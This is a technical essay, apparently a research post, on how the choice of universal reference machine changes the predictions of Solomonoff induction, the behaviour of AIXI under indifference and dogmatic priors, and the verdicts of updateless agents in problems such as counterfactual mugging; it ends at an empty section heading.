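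Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such machines "gruesome", after grue, a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. The green emeralds seen so far fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but a gruesome machine makes the grue hypothesis the simpler one.

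Rathmanner and Hutter reply that a forecaster with little new data still has prior knowledge. They propose putting this prior knowledge y in front of the new data x and predicting the continuation of yx. In the extreme case, y contains all of science, so yx is long even when x is short, and the choice of machine should make little difference.

Their bound on future errors makes clear what this achieves. Once the forecaster has seen a history h of n bits, the expected total of all later errors is at most

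(K(μ | h) + K(n)) · ln 2 + a constant,

where K(μ | h) is the length of the shortest program for the source when the machine can consult h. Their example is a picture of about a million bits that repeats for ever. Before the first copy, the bound is around 700,000. After one copy, a program for the source only has to repeat what is already in the history, so K(μ | h) is tiny. In the same way, if the laws that govern x are written somewhere in y, a program can refer to them instead of stating them, and it matters much less how many bits they would have taken on each machine.

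But the constant at the end of the formula still depends on the machine, even with prior knowledge. Let N be the number of bits in yx, and suppose a machine runs any input that begins with 0 by passing the rest to U_nice and flipping every output bit after the Nth. If the input begins with ten 1s, the machine runs the rest on U_nice and leaves the output unchanged. This machine is universal, and its predictions for the first N bits are the same as U_nice's. At the next bit, the programs whose output is flipped have 512 times the weight of the others. If U_nice gives almost no chance that the next bit is 0, the new machine gives a 99.8% chance that it is.

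Adding more knowledge to y doesn't help, because we can build the machine with a larger N. The machine also doesn't have to be as extreme as U_bad, since it needs only ten extra bits to imitate U_nice. To imitate this machine, U_nice needs a description of N, which takes about 40 bits in binary if N is a trillion, and a short routine for the rest. A forecaster who uses this machine makes one confident mistake and then recovers. That mistake is a negligible part of the total error over a trillion bits, but it could be on the one prediction that matters.

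Rathmanner and Hutter's reply therefore works if we choose the machine without regard to the data. Sterkenburg similarly points out that if we fix two machines first, the difference in complexity per bit between them shrinks to zero as strings get longer, but if we fix the string first, we can choose machines that make the difference in total complexity as large as we like. Rathmanner and Hutter's reply doesn't explain why we should reject a machine that has N built into it.

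### Neth's dilemma

No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so a forecaster must use something else. Defenders of the prior usually propose a computable approximation, such as one that runs each program for only a limited number of steps. Neth argues that they can't then also appeal to convergence, because the approximations need not converge.

The uncomputable priors converge because they dominate one another. If one of them gives an event probability zero, so do all the others. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two forecasters who agree on which events have probability zero are each certain that their disagreement will vanish as they observe the same data.

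Computable forecasters may differ in which sequences they give positive probability. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable forecaster gives probability zero to some computable sequence. We can build such a sequence one bit at a time by calculating the forecaster's probabilities for the next bit and choosing a bit with probability 1/2 or less. The probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half at every step, so the whole sequence has probability zero. Another computable forecaster can give this sequence a positive probability.

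Suppose one forecaster always gives each bit a probability of 1/2. Putnam's procedure, with ties resolved as 0, then produces 0000…. Suppose a second forecaster starts with half its weight on 0000… and half on a fair coin. If the data are all 0s, the second forecaster becomes nearly certain that the next bit will be 0, while the first stays at 1/2. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which implies that this kind of split can arise whenever two forecasters differ about which events have probability zero. At least one of them must then give a positive probability to their ending up in maximal disagreement on the same data.

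Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor is an approximation of Solomonoff's prior on some universal machine with some limit on the computation. We can design the machine so that, within the limit, it imitates only that predictor. The first forecaster therefore counts as an approximation, though calling it one may seem unfair. To rule out such approximations, we again need a reason to prefer some machines to others.

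Sterkenburg argues that raising the computation limit as the data come in, so that no program is excluded forever, doesn't avoid the problem, because the forecaster still has to decide at each step when to stop computing and announce a probability. If the forecaster follows a computable rule for this, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it. If the rule is not computable, the forecaster can't carry it out.

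Neth considers another reply, that an agent's real probabilities are Solomonoff's and the approximations are only tools for reporting them. This would avoid the dilemma, but it requires an agent to have a prior that it can't compute. Neth thinks it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only computable priors. Whether the reply works depends on what it means for an agent to have a particular prior, which Neth leaves unsettled.

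A more promising response is to give up some generality. Suppose two forecasters agree on a list of sources, such as all those that some program can simulate within a set time limit for each bit, and disagree only about the weights. Each forecaster's weighted mixture of these sources can be computable. An event has probability zero in either mixture exactly when every source on the list gives it probability zero, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, and the effect of the different weights on the forecasters' predictions fades as they see more data. Neth anticipates this response and objects that it rules out some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid.

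That is a fair objection to the claim that the prior is universal, but it isn't specific to forecasters who agree on a list. By Putnam's argument, every computable forecaster rules out some computable sequences. Forecasters who share a list of possible sources still converge, but the dilemma shows that computability alone can't supply the list.

### Conditions of the theorem

Solomonoff's theorem relies on data that keep arriving, because it bounds the total prediction error over the whole sequence. For any fixed history, some universal machine makes the next prediction badly wrong.

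It also counts errors only along the sequence that the forecaster observes. The expectation weights each history by its probability under the source, so a prediction made after a zero-probability history adds nothing to the total and can stay wrong forever. An agent that never tries an action gets no data about what would have happened if it had.

The theorem also covers only prediction error, and it weights every squared error equally, regardless of which decisions depend on the prediction. But the harm from a mistaken choice depends on the stakes, which can be large enough that a tiny error in a probability changes what an agent should do.

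## What happens when an agent acts on a universal prior?

A forecaster receives the next bit of data whatever it predicts, so it soon gets evidence against a bad hypothesis. An agent's actions, however, help determine which evidence it gets. In prediction, changing the reference machine alters only the constants in the guarantees, although *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that these may be large because they grow exponentially with the compiler constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent has no comparable protection, because on some universal machines it can reason flawlessly from its prior and still behave absurdly forever.

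### AIXI

The agent they studied is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as an idealized agent that learns to act in an unknown environment. At every step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's actions. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. It gives each a positive weight, and the weighted sum is a universal mixture ξ, as it was for predictors. A universal machine that takes coin flips as one input and the agent's actions as another can also generate ξ.

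Later rewards usually count for less. Let r₁, r₂, … be the rewards and γ₁, γ₂, … the discount factors, non-negative numbers with a finite sum. The value of policy π in environment ν is

V_ν(π) = the expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

which always lies between 0 and 1. If the factors are zero after step m, the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps and doesn't care what happens afterwards. AIXI follows a policy that has the highest value in ξ. No program can compute that policy exactly.

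AIXI reweighs the environments after each observation, as the conditioning agent does. But Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that reaching a history doesn't change what AIXI had planned to do there, provided that its discounting is time-consistent. AIXI's environments respond only to the actions the agent actually takes, which excludes Omega, who responds to what the agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way. So an updateless agent that faced only such environments, with the same weights, could adopt AIXI's policy at the outset, and a bad choice of universal machine would then affect both agents in the same way.

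### Scrambled actions

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes every policy optimal over a finite lifetime. For a lifetime of m steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1, the prior uses a machine built from an ordinary universal machine U. This machine reads the first m bits of its input as a key and runs the rest on U. At each step where the key has a 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to U. After step m, it passes the actions on unchanged.

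With m = 2, the coin flips produce the keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probability 1/4 each. If the agent plays 01, the program on U receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, all equally likely. If the agent plays 11, the program receives 11, 10, 01 or 00, again all equally likely. The rewards therefore have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. AIXI can't improve by learning either, because each bit of the key is independent of the others, so finding out what happened to the first action doesn't help it choose the second.

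The ranking of policies changes on this machine because the program for each scrambled version of a world is exactly as long as the program for the original, whereas on U most scrambled versions would also need a description of the key. Every ordinary program is also m bits longer than on U, but that alone would not change the ranking.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machine is contrived. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it makes AIXI indifferent between actions only for the lifetime it was built for. If the agent's lifetime is extended and the machine stays the same, the later actions have their usual effects, and AIXI is no longer indifferent.

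### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior also works for an agent with an unlimited lifetime, and it can make AIXI follow almost any rule one likes. Choose a computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Now define an environment ν that produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0, and then 0 at every later step. Leike and Hutter call this state hell. A program can approximate ν's probabilities from below, so ν is one of the environments that AIXI considers anyway. For any small positive number ε, the new mixture is

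ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

It is still universal because it contains everything in ξ, with each weight multiplied by ε/2.

Let ε be 0.01. Then ν has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1, so their shares of the total are about 0.9901 and 0.0099. (The remaining 0.495 is unassigned, which a semimeasure permits.) If the agent has followed π so far, ν has given each observation and reward the same probability as ξ has, so the ratio is still 100 to 1.

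Suppose also that, according to ξ, going on with π is worth only 0.02, while some other action would bring the maximum reward at every step forever. If the agent follows π, it expects 0.02 under both hypotheses. If it departs from π, it expects

0.9901 · 0 + 0.0099 · 1 = 0.0099.

The agent therefore follows π and gives up a fifty-fold improvement, as measured by ξ. The size of the improvement doesn't matter, since no departure from π can be worth more than 0.0099. Whenever π's value under ξ is above 0.01, π's next action is the only optimal one. If that value falls below 0.01, the agent may depart from π because it then has little to lose.

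If the agent departed from π once and received any positive reward, ν's weight would fall to zero and the agent would act from then on as an ordinary AIXI. A forecaster on a bad machine gets such evidence without having to act. But ν differs from the ordinary mixture only in what it predicts after a departure from π, so this agent, which never departs, never gets the evidence.

A dogmatic prior can spoil even sequence prediction if the agent has to state its predictions as actions. Leike and Hutter suppose that each correct guess of a bit earns 1, each wrong guess earns 0, and the policy π guesses only every third bit correctly. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about π then earns 1/3 per step on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. The agent still learns to predict the sequence, because it learns which of π's guesses will be wrong and can infer the correct bit from the two possible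 values. It makes π's wrong guesses anyway because it expects zero reward forever if it departs from π.

An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes. Hutter proved that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with a horizon of one step, and Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is too hedonistic for hell to deter it. Once it foresees that π's next guess will earn nothing, departing from π has the higher expected reward, even with a 99% chance of a zero. The correct guess then earns a reward and eliminates ν. An agent with a longer horizon also foresees the wasted step but weighs it against all the rewards that π will earn later, so the escape is of little use to an agent that has to plan.

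### Learning only about what one does

Leike proves a theorem that covers both the good beliefs and the bad behaviour. If the true environment μ is one of those the agent considers, and the agent follows a policy π, then with probability one the difference between the value the mixture assigns to π and π's true value in μ shrinks to zero. The proof of this result, called on-policy convergence, resembles the one for forecasters. Because μ has positive weight, the mixture's predictions of what will happen under π merge with the true ones, and π has nearly the same value in two environments that predict nearly the same future rewards.

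The theorem holds for AIXI on every universal machine, including the dogmatic ones. It doesn't cover policies that the agent never tries. If the agent underestimates such a policy, it has no reason to try it, so it may never find out that the estimate was too low.

Choosing a well-behaved machine does not fully solve this problem. Laurent Orseau proved that no agent of this kind learns to act optimally in every computable environment, whatever its prior. In the environment used in the proof, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the alternative leads through a long stretch of zero rewards. The agent tries the alternative for a while, then stops for good because the reward it expects to lose in another trial outweighs the expected gain. But the list also contains an environment that is identical up to that moment and in which the alternative then becomes the better choice. In that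 environment, the agent falls short of the best possible value by 1/2 at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The choice of machine affects when the agent stops exploring and what it has found by then.

Bayesian agents do learn to act optimally in some classes of environment. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if, roughly, the agent can always get back to every state, whatever it has done. Hutter proved that an agent becomes optimal in such environments if its mixture contains only ergodic processes and its effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that carry nearly all the discounted value, grows without limit. Exploring the whole process takes a roughly fixed number of steps, so as the horizon grows, the value lost to exploring becomes a negligible part of the value at stake.

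Both conditions exclude many cases. Leike points out that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can trap an agent even when the agent considers only ergodic processes. It also isn't enough for the real environment to be ergodic, because AIXI's mixture includes every computable environment, including those with a hell, a bad state the agent can't escape. That possibility affects the agent's choices even if no such state exists.

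### How contrived are the machines?

U_bad was easy to recognise as contrived because an ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate it. Leike and Hutter list the corresponding figures for their own machines, and Leike adds one for the Gödel prior. All of these figures are upper bounds. K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which the ordinary machine U imitates itself.

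| Prior | Extra bits the bad machine needs to run U's programs | Extra bits U needs to run the bad machine's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Gödel | 0 | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant |

For an agent that lives a million steps, the indifference prior needs a million extra bits in one direction, so a limit on compiler size would exclude it. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude, because with ε = 0.01 the formula gives only seven bits in one direction. The weights in the calculation above would need eight, and those in Leike's later version of the proof need seven. In the other direction, the size depends mostly on K(U) and K(π). Tromp's language can express a universal machine in 232 bits, and "always do nothing" is a very short policy, so the total is probably in the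 hundreds of bits. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by about that much.

The Gödel prior needs no extra bits in the first direction because its machine does exactly what U does. It targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable relative of AIXI. AIXItl considers programs up to a certain length and uses only those for which it finds a proof, within a length limit, that they never overstate the value of their own policy. Alongside the ordinary computation, Leike's machine searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high value. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, and every program has the same output and weight as on U. But by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the search will fail. No program therefore passes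 the test, and AIXItl has nothing to run. A computable agent can thus depend on how its machine is described as well as on the weights it produces.

Leike and Hutter think we should count all of these machines as unnatural, but they don't have a criterion that would exclude them. Selecting machines by how short their compilers are only moves the arbitrary choice to the machine on which we measure the compilers. Their theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that a language chosen in good faith would behave this way. An ordinary machine gives some weight to environments that punish departures from π and some to environments that punish π itself. Nobody has calculated the net effect on, say, Tromp's machine. AIXI would misbehave only if the net threatened loss from departing from π outweighed everything the agent expects to gain.

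### Every policy can be the best one

The dogmatic prior result can be strengthened when the agent's lifetime is finite. With finitely many actions, observations and rewards, only finitely many histories fit into m steps. After each of them, π has positive value under ξ, because some environments with positive weight give rewards. If ε is smaller than all of these values, the threat of hell outweighs the alternatives at every history π can reach, so π's action is always the only optimal one. This works for any deterministic policy, because a finite table can store its actions for m steps. Every such policy therefore has a mixture under which only its actions are optimal at the histories it can reach, whereas all policies tie under the single mixture given by the indifference prior.

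With an unlimited lifetime, discounting means that for any chosen fraction of the total value, there is a step k after which rewards contribute less than that fraction. If AIXI copies a computable policy π for the first k steps, its value differs from π's by less than that fraction in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

These results undermine a well-known definition of machine intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. The score of a policy is its weighted value across all of them:

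Υ(π) = the sum of w(ν) · V_ν(π) over all environments ν.

This score has the same form as the quantity an updateless agent maximises, with discounted reward as the utility. AIXI gets the highest possible score if both use the same weights.

If the score weights environments differently from AIXI's prior, AIXI can score near the bottom. Suppose AIXI's first action on an ordinary machine is a. Define an environment in which a leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, and give this environment weight 0.999 in the score. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. AIXI can also do badly if the score stays fixed and its prior changes. Some computable policy scores almost as badly as an agent that tries to minimise its reward, and an AIXI that is dogmatic about that policy will score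 almost as badly too. There are also universal mixtures under which doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) and Young summarise the result by saying that the choice of machine can make any agent or policy optimal. This is true for a finite lifetime. For an unlimited lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove only that the choice of machine can make any computable policy arbitrarily close to optimal.

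*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It uses AIXI as the upper limit of the Legg–Hutter score and describes the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice", since algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. It correctly states that AIXI is optimal on average under that prior. But the same is true for any choice of weights, because the agent that maximises a weighted average always has the highest weighted average. The dogmatic AIXI, for example, is optimal under its own prior. Information theory gives reasons for using some universal prior, but these reasons don't rule out Leike and Hutter's examples, which all use one.

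Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't involve weights: a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists this among the good properties of universal Bayesian agents, but warns that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

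Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments. If a policy σ did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in some, the two would have to choose different actions after some history h. But π does better than σ in the environment that reproduces h and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise, which is a contradiction. A short program can compute this environment even if no program computes π, because it only has to store h and one action. An agent that ignores its observations and acts at random is also Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer AIXI.

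### Adding exploration

If the problem is too little exploration, the agent can be made to explore more than is optimal under its prior, as in Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013). At each step, the agent calculates how much it could expect to learn about which environment it is in by acting purely to gain information. If this amount exceeds a threshold, which falls gradually towards zero, the agent explores for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would.

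Lattimore proved that in every environment on the list, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero, provided its effective horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps taken. The guarantee doesn't depend on the machine. Exploring would also correct the dogmatic agent, since it would eventually make the agent depart from π, and a single positive reward would then rule out the threat.

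Leike proved a similar guarantee for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment over an effective horizon, and draws again. With weights of 100 to 1, the agent would ignore the threat of hell after about one draw in a hundred. The extra trials can lose a lot of reward, though. In an example of Leike's, one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of a hundred others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward and discounts the future enough stays with the first lever and loses one unit over a hundred rounds. Thompson sampling tries about fifty levers before it finds the best one and loses about fifty units. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts its future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. In the long run,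 it comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour if its prior contains a "grain of truth".

Long-run guarantees ignore any finite number of steps and give the agent no reason to avoid traps. Once an agent has fallen into a state where every action earns nothing, every action is optimal, so the agent satisfies the guarantee. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, because a trap might contain something valuable. Leike, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, writes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

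The dogmatic prior shows why exploration can't remove the dependence on the machine altogether. Leaving π frees the agent if the threat is false, but if ν is the true environment, the agent loses all future reward. The agent can't tell from its history which case it is in before it leaves π, because both cases give that history the same probability. How risky the agent should consider the step therefore depends on the initial weights.

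Leike uses an example of Hutter's in which an agent must choose between two actions on its first move, before it has any evidence. In one environment, the first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the second to a reward of 0 forever. In the other environment, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action the agent takes, it would get 0 forever in one of the two environments. If these are the only environments that matter, AIXI picks the action that is right in the environment with the greater prior weight, and the reference machine determines which environment that is.

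## Which verdicts of an updateless agent change with the machine?

In Hutter's example, the agent has to act before it has any evidence, so the reference machine determines its choice. The machine can also determine an updateless agent's choice, even after a lifetime of observation, because the agent still uses the weights it started with.

### Counterfactual mugging with two programs

Replace the coin in counterfactual mugging with two deterministic programs that compute two worlds, A and B. In B, Omega asks the agent for an amount C. In A, Omega asks for nothing and gives the agent G if its policy is to pay in B. Let w(A) and w(B) be the total weights of the programs that compute each world. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying gains w(A) · G and loses w(B) · C, so the agent pays when

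w(A) · G > w(B) · C.

With Nesov's $10,000 and $100, the prize G is 100 times the price C, and an agent that gives the two worlds equal weight pays. Now suppose that the worlds, the money and the agent's preferences stay the same, but on another machine A needs 10 bits more than B. B then has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of A, so the agent refuses, because the prize would have to be more than 1,024 times the price. The verdict changes once the difference reaches seven bits, since 2^6 = 64 is less than 100 and 2^7 = 128 is more.

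The reversal would not happen if the coin were random within a single program. Such a program reads the toss from its random input, so each outcome gets half of the program's weight. A machine that makes the program longer lowers both halves by the same factor. But Nesov assumed the coin is deterministic, so each result needs its own program, and the two programs may differ in length.

Some verdicts are more sensitive to the weights than the one in counterfactual mugging. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmail problem in which the best policy is to refuse to pay even after observing that the blackmailer's virus has been released. Suppose the demand is $100 and the virus does $150 of damage to an agent that refuses. In world A the blackmailer attacks only agents that would pay, and in world B the attack comes regardless. Refusing saves $100 in A and costs an extra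 $50 in B, so with equal weights the agent refuses. If the machine needs two more bits to describe A than B, A gets a quarter of B's weight. The expected saving is then half the expected cost, and the agent pays.

### The margin a verdict needs

The invariance theorem limits how far a change of machine can move these verdicts. As with the complexities of two outputs, the worst case is that one world gains weight while the other loses it. If t and r are again the strings that let R and T run each other's programs, then

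change in log₂(w(A)/w(B)) ≤ length of t + length of r, in either direction.

The margin of a verdict is log₂ of (w(A) · G)/(w(B) · C). The agent pays if the margin is positive and refuses if it is negative. A verdict reached on R is sure to hold on T only if the size of its margin exceeds the sum of the two compiler constants. With equal weights, the margin in Nesov's problem is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

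If the two constants add up to 400 bits, the weighted gain must exceed the weighted loss by a factor of 2^400, or about 10^120. An agent that gave the worlds equal weight would need a prize of more than 10^122 dollars in return for its $100. If each constant is only 30 bits, in the range Levin hoped for, the prize would still have to exceed 10^20 dollars.

The same rule works for any number of worlds. The two quantities to compare are the total weighted gain in the worlds where paying does better and the total weighted loss in the worlds where it does worse. If both totals are finite, changing the machine changes each one by no more than the factors that bound its members, so their ratio can change by no more than it can with two worlds.

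A verdict with a smaller margin may also stay the same, but no margin is large enough to guarantee the same verdict on every machine. A variant of U_bad can compute A when its input begins with 0, and run an ordinary machine only after n ones. Whatever the size of the prize, the agent pays if n is large enough, and refuses if A and B are also swapped.

### When observations separate the worlds

An updating agent avoids much of this dependence on the choice of machine because observations change its weights. In many problems an updateless agent makes the same choices as an updating one, and in those problems evidence reduces its dependence just as much.

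Take a single decision, and let h be the history that the agent has observed when it acts. Suppose the utility of each world depends only on what the agent does after the history it sees in that world. Sort the worlds by history. The value of a policy π becomes

V(π) = the sum over all histories h of [the sum of w(p) · u(p, π(h)) over the worlds p in which the agent sees h],

where u(p, a) is the utility of world p if the agent takes action a there. The action after h appears in only one bracket, so the agent can find the best policy by maximising each bracket on its own. An updating agent that has seen h keeps only that bracket and rescales it, which, as in Dai's urn example, doesn't change which action is best. The two agents therefore choose alike.

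Economists rely on this agreement when they treat a series of decisions as one plan made at the start. Hanany and Klibanoff define dynamic consistency as requiring updated preferences to respect the choices planned beforehand, and they call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, pairs it with consequentialism, roughly the requirement that an agent ignore branches that did not happen. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule can satisfy both, and together they justify planning backwards from the last decision. This framework assumes that what happens in each state depends on what the agent does in that state. Omega's offer breaks that assumption, so an agent that meets Omega has to give up either consequentialism, as an updateless agent does, or dynamic consistency,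 as a conditioning agent does.

If the worlds involve chance, each world enters the bracket for h with its weight multiplied by the probability that it produces h, so evidence can overcome a bad choice of machine. Suppose a change of machine shifts the ratio between the weights of two worlds by 400 bits towards the false one, and each observation is twice as probable in the true world as in the false one. After 400 observations, the ratio is back to what it was before the change of machine and before any evidence. Another 20 observations multiply it by about a million in favour of the true world.

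### One action that counts in several worlds

In the two-program mugging, the agent's action after it hears Omega's request affects world A, where it never hears the request. So A has to appear in the bracket for that history with its full weight, w(A), even though the probability of hearing the request in A is zero. If the agent in B later observes a million more facts incompatible with A, the ratio of the two weights is still w(A)/w(B).

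The discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on whether updateless agents can learn, includes an example of an agent that does not know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable. In the rainbow universe, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. In the puppy universe, puppies are worth 90 and rainbows nothing. The agent starts with equal weights on the two universes and then observes which one it is in. Making whichever is valuable there has an expected value of ½ · 100 + ½ · 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. The first policy is best for any positive weights, so the choice of machine does not change the verdict.

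Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the agent makes in the other universe matters as much as what it makes in the hypothesis's own. The essay calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is now worth ½ · 200 = 100, always making puppies is worth ½ · 180 = 90, and matching is still worth 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows in both universes, even where it has observed that puppies are what matters. If another machine shifts the ratio by one bit, to weights of 1/3 for rainbows and 2/3 for puppies, the three policies are worth about 67, 120 and 93, and the agent makes puppies in both universes.

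When the choice of machine changes an updateless agent's verdict, repeating the problem does not remove the difference. In another case from the essay, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, always appealing to the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have been paying out $10,000 a week. Each week adds the same weighted gain and the same weighted loss, so an agent that pays in the first week pays every week, and one that refuses in the first week always refuses. By contrast, two forecasters with different machines can disagree only by a bounded total amount on a computable source, however long they continue.

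The essay's main objection concerns broad priors. Its example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward any agent with a policy of updating on its observations. If an agent on Earth initially gave Lizard World a probability of 50%, and the lizards paid more than Omega does, it would refuse Omega on Earth to get the lizards' reward. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many possible worlds, but a broad prior contains many worlds like Lizard World.

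One commenter replied that the influence of such worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards an action there may be another that punishes it. The essay's author admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel, and still expected these worlds to influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own branch in many situations. Exact cancellation would require each pair of opposed worlds to have equal weight. Even if the programs for two such worlds are equally long on one machine, a difference of a few bits on another is enough to leave a net reward or punishment for the action.

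The same question arises about No-mega, who pays agents that would have refused Omega. According to one reply in *Does UDT *really* get counter-factually mugged?*, an updateless agent presumably uses a broad prior like the universal one, and pays because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* argued that "I see Omega" should be much more probable than "I see Omega, and also Nomega is watching". That is a reason to think muggers are more likely, but it covers only a No-mega who shares a world with Omega. A No-mega in a separate world still has to work out how the agent would respond to Omega's offer, so a program for that world probably has to describe both the offer and No-mega's own rule.

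This is a reasonable argument for an ordinary machine. With Nesov's amounts, the agent pays if No-mega's worlds have less than about half the weight of Omega's, which requires just over one extra bit. If No-mega's worlds need 100 extra bits on one machine, the agent pays on every machine whose two compiler constants relative to that one add up to less than about 99 bits. For larger sums, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent pays, and the agent refuses on a machine with a short codeword for No-mega's world.

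The calculation is more fragile because Omega's worlds are improbable. If the shortest program for Omega is 1,000 bits long, any world with a program of about that length can affect the verdict if its outcome depends on the same decision, and there could be an enormous number of such worlds. Thought experiments normally exclude them all by specifying the prior.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reaches a similar conclusion by considering learning. It suggests that reasonable priors will eventually agree in practice, but says that updatelessness "throws that argument out the window" and is likely to amplify any fault in the prior. The essay then considers an agent that honours only the commitments it would have made once it knew the basic facts about its universe. This agent drops the worlds that those facts exclude, so the weights of those worlds no longer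 affect its choices. It would also refuse to pay Omega if the result of the relevant coin toss were among those facts.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a gradual version, called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best by its weights as updated on the observations up to some earlier time f(t), and f(t) grows without limit. The agent can pay Omega for a while, but eventually it takes the coin toss into account and stops. The original weights of the excluded worlds then no longer matter. However, the agent abandons the policy it preferred at the start, so it would have had a reason to modify itself to prevent this. The essay offers Eventual Learning mainly to show how readily an updateless agent can refuse to learn, and does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

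*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a more basic difficulty. An agent can do what its earlier self would have thought wisest if its prior already contains every possibility, but a real agent has to think of new ones, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all the decisions. A universal mixture avoids this difficulty for computable worlds by including them all from the beginning, but this also fixes the ratio of prior weights between any two of them at a value that depends on the machine.

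### Worlds with the same observations

Updating removes only the worlds that the observations count against. Suppose worlds p and q give the agent's history h the same probability. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by that probability and divides both by the same total, so

w(p | h)/w(q | h) = w(p)/w(q).

An updating agent therefore keeps the original probability ratio between these worlds for as long as they look the same. Suppose it must decide whether to press a button whose effect it can never observe, and that effect is worth +1 in p and −1 in q. If p is one bit shorter than q on machine R and one bit longer on machine T, the agent presses the button on R but not on T, however much it has observed. The dogmatic prior works for the same reason, because the threat of hell and the ordinary mixture give every history the same probability while the agent obeys.

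A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* used a case like this to ask whether only updateless agents depend on the prior in this way. A Bayesian might start out fairly sure that a God who never intervenes on Earth will reward people after death for not eating apples. No observation during life counts against this, so the Bayesian never eats an apple. The author agreed that the point was important but thought that updateless agents are significantly worse off, because they have both this problem and the Lizard World problem.

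The choice of machine affects how much weight an agent gives to each possible world. For an updating agent, this influence seems to persist among the worlds that fit its observations equally well. For an updateless agent, it also persists between those worlds and the ones its observations have ruled out, if the ruled-out worlds respond to its policy. If the agent's utility depends only on its own complete sequence of perceptions, two worlds that would always look the same to it have the same utility, so their relative weight cannot affect a decision. The relative weight of worlds that have looked the same so far but will look different later can still matter.

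Counterfactual mugging can become a case of identical observations. Suppose that in world A, Omega predicts the agent's choice by running an exact simulation of the agent hearing the request. The agent then cannot tell from the request whether it is the real agent in B or the simulated one in A. Paying helps if it is the simulation and hurts otherwise. An updating agent that cares about the real agent in A, and counts one copy in each world, gives the two possibilities odds of w(A) to w(B). It therefore decides by the same inequality as the updateless agent, and its verdict depends on the machine in the same way.

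However, beliefs about one's location cannot replace updatelessness in every problem. A theory of self-locating belief determines how confident an agent should be about which copy it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a simple decision problem in which exactly one policy looks best beforehand, but under certain conditions no such theory lets a causal decision theorist reach it.

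### Verdicts that hold on every machine

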